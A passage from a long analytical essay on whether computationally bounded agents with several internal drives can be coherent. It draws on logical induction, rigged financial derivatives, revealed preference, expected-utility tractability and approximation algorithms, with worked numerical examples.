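Suppose drive A holds one large item and drive B holds three hundred small ones, with values that run to many digits. One set of the small items adds up to the right value to trade for the large one and leave both drives better off, but every known method of finding it could take longer than the agent has. On a strict view of coherence, the agent makes a mistake by keeping what it holds, because that choice is dominated, meaning that another available option is better for both drives. On a relative view, coherence depends on the observer, and the agent is coherent relative to an observer who couldn't find the trade either.

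An argument for the strict view is that A and B already know the value of every item and only have to work out what follows. Thornley compared an agent that misses an unforeseen trade to someone who didn't buy the winning lottery ticket, but that person lacked a fact about the world.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call this second kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory does not allow for it. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of what it follows from, so a reasoner that obeys them must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

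On the strict view of coherence, an agent's drives should be as sure of the best trade as they are of their own values. No agent with limited time can meet this standard in general. The standard is also pass-or-fail, so an agent that misses one deal in a million fails along with one that misses nearly all of them.

### Prices that no fast trader can beat

The relative view starts from the fact that a trader who wants to profit from an agent's mistakes has to find them first. Garrabrant and colleagues built a formal standard on this idea. It concerns beliefs about mathematical sentences and works like a stock market:

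1. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. Every day, the reasoner posts a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means that the reasoner is 75% confident.
3. A slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes proofs over time.
4. Traders look at the prices and choose what to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if it can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

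A trader's net worth depends on which unproved sentences are true, so the definition covers every possibility that the published proofs haven't yet ruled out. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's net worth is bounded below but not above across all days and all these possibilities. The reasoner's prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner.

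Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader exploits the reasoner, because it has never had more than $50 at stake and gains 50 cents a day forever after.

A trader can also profit from prices that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one it is.

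The older "no Dutch book" arguments rule out any set of bets that guarantees the reasoner a loss, while the logical induction criterion rules out only exploitation by strategies that an efficient trader could find. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion. Every trader has prices at which it makes no trades, because its orders must change smoothly with the prices. If it buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. The program combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adds more of them each day, and posts prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

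The relative standard allows an agent to know roughly how often its drives miss a beneficial trade without knowing on which days. Suppose the drives face a new subset-sum trade every day, and a beneficial trade exists on 30% of days. If the pattern looks random to every reasoner with the same running time as the program, the program's probability that a beneficial trade exists today settles near 30%. No efficient trader can then make unlimited profits by betting on which days have one.

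The criterion is weak in other ways. A trader that wins $1,000,000 once and then stops doesn't exploit the reasoner, since the trader's net worth has a ceiling, so any finite number of mistakes is acceptable. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program uses resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and may take a very long time to show its good properties. The criterion also concerns losing bets, so it resembles weak efficiency more than strong. An agent could have unexploitable beliefs and still make none of the trades available between its drives.

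The choice of observer is partly arbitrary too. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, notes that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition. With a stricter limit on traders, a reasoner could meet the standard with less computation but could make more mistakes.

The relative standard also doesn't work for a single trade. If the right payment for A's item is the fourth and ninth small items, a very short program finds it by always proposing those two. Hardness is a property of a whole family of problems, so the criterion covers an endless series of days.

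### A seller who already knows the answer

The short program suggests the strongest reply to the relative view. An adversary doesn't have to search for the answer to a problem it made up. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors takes a search. If the product has a thousand digits, no known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in any plausible time.

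Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, describe a contract built on this difference. It contains a thousand-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller, who chose the factors, can estimate the contract's value fairly well, but even the most sophisticated bank would have no idea what to pay for it.

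Nobody sells such a contract, but Arora and colleagues find a similar problem in products that pool mortgages and other loans. In their model, a seller holds many classes of loans, a few of which are "lemons" in which every loan defaults. In the other classes, each loan defaults with probability one half. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many there are. Suppose each product depends on 100 loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 default.

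| Lemons among the 100 loans | Chance that the product pays nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.16% |
| 40 | 88% |

Suppose a seller has a thousand products and 2,000 lemon loans. If it spreads the lemons evenly, one or two products fail on average, but if it packs them into fifty products, about 45 fail.

Packing this crude would be easy to notice because the fifty products would share far too many classes. A more careful seller rigs only a small fraction of the portfolio's products. A buyer with unlimited computation could still catch this by checking every possible set of lemon classes, but with 10,000 classes, 200 of them lemons, there are about 10^424 sets. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time method can tell a carefully rigged portfolio from a random one. No algorithm known when they wrote contradicted this assumption, but it is less established than P ≠ NP.

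They then compare how much the lemons can cost buyers. The table applies their formulas to products that depend on 10,000 loans each, with four loan classes for every product. It ignores constant and logarithmic factors and gives each loss as a share of what buyers would lose if they bought the loans directly. In a tranched product, defaults beyond the threshold reduce the payment instead of cancelling it.

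| What the seller offers | Randomly built | Secretly rigged |
|---|---|---|
| Product that pays all or nothing | 4% | 200% |
| Tranched product | 0.04% | 2% |

Pooling protects buyers who can check the pools, but buyers who can't lose more from the all-or-nothing product than from the lemons, because it pays nothing even when a third of its loans are sound. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the seller cheated even after they have lost their money.

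The relative standard must therefore account for what an observer knows as well as how fast it can compute. Logical induction does so only in part. If a seller generates its traps with a fixed program, that program is an efficiently computable trader, and the reasoner's prices must eventually take it into account. A seller who draws fresh secret numbers every day isn't following a fixed program, so the criterion as stated gives no guarantee against it.

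A bounded agent can protect itself from dishonest sellers by treating every product that it can't check as rigged. But it then also turns down honest sellers whose products look the same, so it can avoid being exploited only by passing up some real gains.

The agent could also insist on deals that cannot contain a trap. *Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010), a response to an earlier version of the argument, shows that if sellers must build their products in a certain form, the placement of lemons barely affects the products' value. Drives could likewise accept only contracts that follow a public rule, though this would exclude good contracts of other forms.

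Honest drives wouldn't set traps for one another, but an outsider could set one for the composite agent, whether its drives bargained or had already merged. The hidden trade between A and B differs because nobody planted it and nobody profits while it stays hidden. If an outsider knew of the trade, the agent would gain from being told.

### What a record of choices can show

An observer who sees only an agent's choices may be unable to detect its computational limits. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) studied consumers who choose what to buy within a budget. Finding the best purchase can be computationally hard, but they proved that if a set of purchases fits any utility-maximizing consumer, it also fits one whose utility function is easy to maximize. *Complexity and economics* (2011) adds that this function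 is easy to maximize for every budget, including ones the observer never saw.

Suppose, for example, that a shopper bought bundle X when X, Y and Z were all affordable, Y when only Y and Z were, and Z when only Z was. These choices fit a utility function that ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and values any other bundle by the best of the three it contains. The shopper can maximize this function by buying the first of X, Y and Z that is affordable. We can't tell from the choices whether the shopper used this rule or solved a hard problem each time.

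The result applies only if some utility function fits the record. Drives that find some deals and miss others may leave a record that no utility function fits, which would reveal their limits.

An agent's record of choices can also look coherent while its drives miss a gain. In the earlier auction with four items, suppose the agent always gives everything to drive 3, for a total of 12. A utility function that ranks this division highest fits the record. But a different division is worth 14, and with side payments it would make all three drives better off.

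### When the axioms cost too much

Computational limits do restrict behaviour when choices involve risk. Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, considers an insurance company that must accept or reject contracts from many clients. It wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its reserves after all payments. Suppose it has reserves of 10, and wet and dry summers are equally likely. The first contract brings in 8 if the summer is wet and costs 6 if it is dry. The second does the reverse.

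| Contracts accepted | Reserves if wet | Reserves if dry | Expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 2.30 |
| First only | 18 | 4 | 2.14 |
| Second only | 4 | 18 | 2.14 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 2.48 |

The company should accept both, although each is a bad deal alone. With thousands of contracts, choosing the best set is NP-hard.

Camara proves that, unless P = NP, a company must behave as if it judged each contract separately if it chooses in polynomial time, obeys the expected-utility axioms and doesn't care about the order of its clients. Such a company treats the two contracts alike, since each is an even chance of gaining 8 or losing 6. If it rejects them, it misses the certain gain of 2 that they provide together. If it accepts them, it would also accept two copies of the first contract, which would leave it 2 short of its obligations after a dry summer.

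A greedy method that breaks the axioms guarantees at least half of the best possible result, but no fast method that obeys them can guarantee any fixed share of that result as the number of clients grows.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, extends this to a "choice trilemma". For many goals, and under standard conjectures about hardness, an agent's choices can have any two of these properties but not all three:

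- A computer can make them in polynomial time.
- They guarantee a fixed share of the best result.
- They obey the expected-utility axioms.

Without the assumption that order doesn't matter, a fast agent that obeys the axioms can also let a few decisions depend on one another. For instance, it can separately plan which sunscreen and which winter coat it would buy in each place, and then choose where to live.

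These results are a problem for anyone who wants coherence to mean both obeying the axioms and missing no gains, because a bounded agent with one of these goals can miss more gains by obeying the axioms. Echenique and colleagues reached a different answer partly because they asked about a finite record of purchases, while Camara's agent must be able to choose from any menu, however large.

### Counting computation as part of the outcome

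Another way to defend a bounded agent is to count the computation it uses against the value it maximizes. In the earlier search problem, where each look reduced the payoff by 0.2, drives that accepted the first deal worth 8 regularly missed better ones but did best overall. A missed deal may not be an improvement once we account for the search needed to find it.

This defence can excuse anything if we can set the computational costs however we like. Suppose an agent trades A for B, B for C and C for A, and pays a cent each time. We could claim that refusing a trade takes two cents' worth of thought, so paying one cent is always cheaper. The money pump then counts as maximization, and no behaviour could count as incoherent. The Coase theorem has the same problem if "transaction cost" can cover whatever stopped the deal, because then no counterexample is possible.

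The claim makes predictions if we decide how to value computation before we look at the choices, for example by measuring how long a calculation takes and what else the agent could do with the time. Suppose a deal is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. The agent does best to accept the first deal worth at least 9 if examining each deal takes time worth 0.05, at least 8 if the time is worth 0.2, and at least 7 if it is worth 0.45. An agent that accepts the first deal worth at least 8 in all three cases isn't maximizing, even after we count its computation.

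Even when we have measured how much computation an agent uses to find trades, its method can still be criticized. A program that wastes steps may choose the best threshold given how much computation it uses and still do worse than a more efficient program. Bounded optimality compares whole programs on the same machine. By this standard, a missed trade counts against an agent only if some other program that its hardware could run would do better across all the situations the agent faces.

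### Gaps in preferences without any drives

Limited computation can also make an agent with only one set of preferences behave as if it had several drives. Suppose a planner with a single utility function is comparing two projects and has so far established only that project A is worth between 5 and 9 and project B between 6 and 7. It switches only when it is certain to gain, so it keeps whichever project it has, even if half a point is added to the value of either one. Its choices match those of an agent with two drives that can each veto a switch, one valuing A at 5 and B at 7, and the other valuing A at 9 and B at 6.

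These two "drives" are just possible results of a calculation the planner hasn't finished. If it finishes and finds that A is worth 7.5 and B 6.5, it ranks A first and the gap disappears. With Rest and Curiosity, the value of each hour to each drive is already known, but the two drives together still don't rank "Rest has both" against "Curiosity has both".

The planner doesn't need a contract to fill its gap either. If it thinks every value in each range is equally likely, the average is 7 for A and 6.5 for B, so it can choose A before it finishes. These probabilities can't settle a conflict between Rest and Curiosity, because the two drives would first have to agree on how much weight each gets.

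An observer therefore can't conclude that an agent contains several drives just from seeing it refuse trades in both directions. Giving the agent the result of the calculation and offering the trades again would help distinguish the possible causes. The planner would now accept one of the trades, and so would A and B if someone showed them the right set of small items. Two drives that really want different things would go on refusing. An agent can also have both kinds of gap at once. Curiosity might veto a swap only because it hasn't yet worked out what it could do with the morning, and withdraw its objection an hour later.

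## Does the shortfall close as the agent gains computation?

An agent that misses a beneficial trade today might find it next year on a faster computer. Whether its shortfall is permanent depends on what we hold fixed while its computation grows.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

The set of choices could stay the same as the agent gains computation. If three drives always divide the same forty hours, a computer a million times faster cuts the exhaustive search in the earlier example from 385 years to about 3.4 hours. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, argues that an intractable problem isn't necessarily an impossible one. Whether the available hardware can get close enough to the answer in the available time is an empirical question. For three hundred hours, though, there are about 10^143 divisions, and no plausible computer could check them one by one.

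The set of choices could also grow with the agent's abilities. An agent that learns to invest money and hire people has more things to divide among its drives. The shortfall never closes if new choices appear faster than the agent can search them.

Finally, the shortfall could be permanent whatever algorithm the agent uses. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method for winner determination exists, but it would be useless if its running time grew as the hundredth power of the number of offers. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some inputs, but the agent might never meet them. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo used the name "Heuristica" for a possible world where NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. An agent will regularly miss trades whatever its algorithm only if the problems it meets are hard on average, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

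The limits on communication would remain even if P = NP, but they matter only for drives that store a great deal of detail.

### What more computation buys

Each extra item triples the work of an exhaustive search among three drives, so ten times the computation lets the agent handle about two more items (3 × 3 = 9), and a thousand times lets it handle about six more (3^6 = 729). A better algorithm can handle more items with the same increase.

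| How the work grows | Ten times the computation | A thousand times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Triples with each item | 2 more items | 6 more items |
| Doubles with each item | 3 more items | 10 more items |
| Rises 10% with each item | 24 more items | 72 more items |
| Grows with the square of the number of items | 3.2 times as many items | 32 times as many items |

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a similar pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In each, performance rose by a roughly equal amount each time computation was multiplied by the same factor. In chess, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 242 more rating points, about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. These are correlations, and none of the five tasks is a search for trades, so we can't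 infer from them how fast an agent's drives would improve.

Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of how much improved algorithms can help. It found that a modern chess program on a single 1994 computer would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level. The program that beat him in the 1990s needed a supercomputer.

One of the five domains, oil drilling at BP, resembles a set of choices that gets harder over time. Ten times the computation raised the success rate of drilling by 43 percentage points, but with the same computation, the rate fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out. By these figures, BP had to roughly double its computation every year to keep its success rate constant.

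### An agent that searches in blocks

An agent with too many items to search every division of them could split the items into blocks, find the best division of each block, and ignore trades across blocks. To see how much it loses, suppose that some pairs of items are linked, meaning that the best owner of one depends on which drive gets the other. A link is satisfied, and worth 1, if its two items go to a suitable combination of drives, and some division satisfies every link. The best division of each block then satisfies every link inside that block. We count every link between blocks as lost, although some would be satisfied by chance.

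If three drives have 260 items in 13 blocks of 20, searching all the blocks takes about 45 billion checks, or 45 seconds at a billion checks a second. The table shows what happens when the agent gets a thousand times as much computation.

| Computation | Items | Largest block it can search | Links lost if they join neighbours in a line | Links lost if they join random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
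| 45 billion checks | 260 | 20 | 4.6% | 92.7% |
| A thousand times more | 260 | 26 | 3.5% | 90.3% |
| A thousand times more | 338 | 26 | 3.6% | 92.6% |
| A thousand times more | 260,000 | 20 | 5.0% | 99.99% |
| A thousand times more | 260 million | 13 | 7.7% | Nearly all |

If links join neighbours, the lost share depends on the computation available per item. It shrinks when computation grows faster than the number of items, stays roughly constant when they grow at the same rate, and rises when the number of items grows faster. If links are random, the lost share shrinks only if the number of items grows by less than about 30% while computation grows a thousandfold.

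The number of missed gains can rise even while their share falls. With a thousand times the computation and 2,400 items, the agent can search blocks of 24. It then loses 99 links between neighbours instead of 12, although the share lost falls from 4.6% to 4.1%.

An agent that recognizes the line can solve it easily by building up the best total item by item, as it could with neighbouring hours. This takes nine comparisons per item, one for each pair of owners, and loses nothing, so the losses in that column come from a poor method.

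The agent could also choose blocks that follow the links, but this doesn't always help enough. Suppose each item in a very large network has three random links. Short loops are rare, so a block of 20 items usually has at most 19 links inside it, while the network has 30 links for every 20 items. The agent therefore loses at least 37% of the links with blocks of 20. A thousand times the computation would allow blocks of 26, which only lowers that minimum to 36%.

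### Proven cases

For some problems, researchers have proved how the lost share depends on computation. Suppose we draw each offer as a point and join two offers with a line if they conflict. If we can draw this map without any lines crossing, a method that Brenda Baker published in 1994 finds a large set of offers that don't conflict:

1. Peel the map into layers, from the outside in.
2. Choose a number k and remove every (k + 1)th layer, which leaves slices at most k layers thick.
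3. Find the best set of offers in each slice exactly.
4. Repeat with each of the k + 1 possible starting layers, and keep the best result.

Each layer is missing from only one of the k + 1 attempts, so at least one attempt loses at most 1/(k + 1) of the best total. *Plane Decompositions as Tools for Approximation* (Agnew and Homan, 2019) gives a running time that grows as 8^k × k × n, where n is the number of points.

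| k | Guaranteed share of the best total | Steps per offer | Time per offer at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 16,384 | 16 millionths of a second |
| 9 | 90% | 1.2 billion | 1.2 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 2.7 × 10^18 | 87 years |

The agent can make the lost share as small as it likes, but each extra layer multiplies the work by more than eight. *Induced Minors, Asymptotic Dimension, and Baker's Technique* (Hickingbotham, 2025) extends the method to many networks with crossing lines, as long as each point has a limited number of links and the network excludes some fixed pattern.

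*Approximation Algorithms for Polynomial-Expansion and Low-Density Graphs* (Har-Peled and Quanrud, 2015) shows that repeated small improvements get close to the best answer if removing a few points always splits the network into separate pieces. Having few links per point isn't enough, because the paper's methods fail on expanders, networks where each point has few links but no small set of points separates large parts. Networks with three random links per point are usually expanders.

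In other cases, a much larger search doesn't shrink the lost share. Suppose each offer covers six items and is worth 1, and the drives repeatedly look for a deal that drops some accepted offers and adds a larger number of new ones. Sviridenko and Ward (2013), in *Large Neighborhood Local Search for the Maximum Set Packing Problem*, constructed cases where this process can stop at half the best total, even if the drives consider every deal involving up to some fixed fraction of all the offers. The number of such deals grows exponentially with the number of offers. With nine items per offer, the process can stop at a third of the best total.

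The construction doesn't cover offers of three items or fewer. Sviridenko and Ward also give a polynomial-time method that guarantees 37.5% of the best total for six-item offers. When offers differ in value, the method in *An Improved Approximation for Maximum Weighted k-Set Packing* (2023) guarantees about 56% of the best total for three-item offers, but only about 2/k for offers of k items when k is large.

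### Cheaper ways to close the gap

Rust lists four ways to make hard economic problems manageable: using their special structure, breaking them into parts, using randomness, and drawing on "knowledge capital", meaning existing methods and institutions. He doubts these are always enough.

Drives could build up a stock of contracts to reuse. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 kinds of situation, its drives can find contracts for five of them a day, and a contract lasts 100 days on average before circumstances change. The agent has about 500 working contracts at any time, enough for half its situations. If contracts last only 20 days, it has enough for a tenth. In that case, ten times the computation would let it cover all 1,000, assuming it can find contracts ten times as fast. But if its circumstances also start changing ten times as fast, contracts last only two days and it again has enough for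 a tenth.

A broad contract covers more situations but fits each one less well. In the two-hour example, Rest and Curiosity could agree that Rest always gets the evening and Curiosity the morning. Suppose their values are reversed one day in ten. On those days the rule gives each drive 1 instead of the 3 it would have had without a deal. Each drive still averages 2.8 a day with the rule, compared with 1.2 without it. Recognizing the exceptions would add 0.2 a day for each drive, so it helps only if the computation it takes is worth less than that.

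Learned heuristics also need most of their computation in advance. The neural network that Kang trained to predict when a quick rule will fail runs in under a millisecond, but the agent must first train such a network, and retrain it whenever its drives' preferences change. The network may also be wrong in a new situation that resembles an old one.

When values have diminishing returns, handing out items one at a time takes little computation and guarantees at least half the best total value. Extra computation doesn't raise that guarantee, and a drive with a veto may refuse the result.

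The agent could also reshape its choices into blocks that can be searched separately. Searching all the divisions of sixty hours among three drives would take more than a trillion years at a billion checks a second. If the agent arranges its projects so that none crosses between three blocks of twenty hours, the search takes about ten seconds. This may exclude good options. For example, if Curiosity's best experiment is worth 10 but crosses a boundary, the agent might have to run a shorter one worth 8. It would then find the best division of its reshaped choices but still lose 2. In an expander, separating the blocks would mean giving up a large share of the links.

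The problem can be harder when the drives don't share what they know. Rust describes a problem that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved NP-hard in 1985. Two agents each see a private signal and must choose rules for acting on their signals that minimize their shared expected cost. If each agent has ten possible signals and ten actions, there are 10^20 pairs of rules. If the agents can share their signals, they only need to choose the best pair of actions for each pair of signals, which takes at most 10,000 comparisons.

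### A broker drive

One drive could specialize as a broker that finds deals for the others. A hundred drives would then each need only one connection, to the broker, instead of looking for partners among thousands of possible pairs. The broker can also reuse its calculations, so the drives don't repeat the same work.

A broker can also fix the weak incentive to search. In the earlier search problem, ten drives netted only 6.52 in total when one of them did all the searching for a tenth of the deal. Suppose a broker instead promises the drives 7 in total and keeps the rest. Because it keeps all of any improvement, it searches as thoroughly as a drive that kept the entire deal. The net total is then 8, of which the drives get 7 and the broker gets 1.

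The broker still faces the same winner determination problem, and it has to learn the drives' values. It may also serve its own interests. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about AI agents that shop or negotiate for people in *The Coasean Singularity?*. A sales platform's agent may have better access to the platform's information but may steer its user towards what benefits the platform. A broker drive that also wanted the evening might leave out deals that gave it to Rest.

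### Does cheaper search lead to less searching?

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to greatly reduce the effort of searching, negotiating and contracting, because software can compare thousands of options with little extra work. But they expect agents to attempt things nobody would have tried before. If applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers may receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose well. Large price differences between sellers remain, although many economists expected the internet to eliminate them by making search easier. Shahidi and colleagues consider the overall effect on welfare an open empirical question.

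The same congestion could affect drives. If each of ten drives can write a hundred offers as easily as ten, the agent has 1,000 offers to compare instead of 100. In the solver tests described earlier, the longest running time rose from minutes to hours for auctions of that size. The agent could limit how many offers each drive makes, but it might miss an important one.

Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, added up the resources used to make exchanges, such as the work of merchants, banks, managers and clerks. By their more conservative estimate, these resources rose from 24% of US output in 1870 to 47% in 1970. They suggest this happened partly because cheaper transport let people buy from more distant suppliers, whom they knew less about, so buyers needed more information and more middlemen.

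Part of this increase came from people paying for services they used to do themselves, and Wallis and North don't claim that total transaction costs rose. Their figures don't measure how many good trades people missed. In *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?* (1988), they argue that this spending isn't waste, since it makes valuable exchanges possible. Likewise, an agent whose drives devote half their computation to finding deals may be doing better than one whose drives devote a tenth.

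### Do highly capable agents leave gains on the table?

Soares limited his claim about competent parties to gains that an outsider could easily point out, but such gains can sometimes be hard for the agent to find. In the block model, an observer who looks at twenty items that happen to span two of the agent's blocks may notice a gain that the agent missed, even if the agent has far more computation. With 260 items, there are about 4 × 10^29 sets of twenty, so the agent can't check them all in advance.

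A capable agent may therefore find more gains than any single observer and still miss some that a large group of observers would find. An agent with a thousand times the computation of one observer has only a thousandth of what a million observers have together. If the observers report what they find, the agent can check each report quickly and take the gain.

Competition only partly supports the claim, because an agent that misses a gain falls behind only if a rival finds and takes it.

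An agent could miss fewer gains by refusing new activities until it could search them thoroughly, but this would usually be a mistake. In the model with neighbouring links, an agent with 260 items gets 247 links right and misses 12. With a thousand times the computation and 260,000 items, it misses about 13,000 links but gets 247,000 right, which makes it about a thousand times better off.
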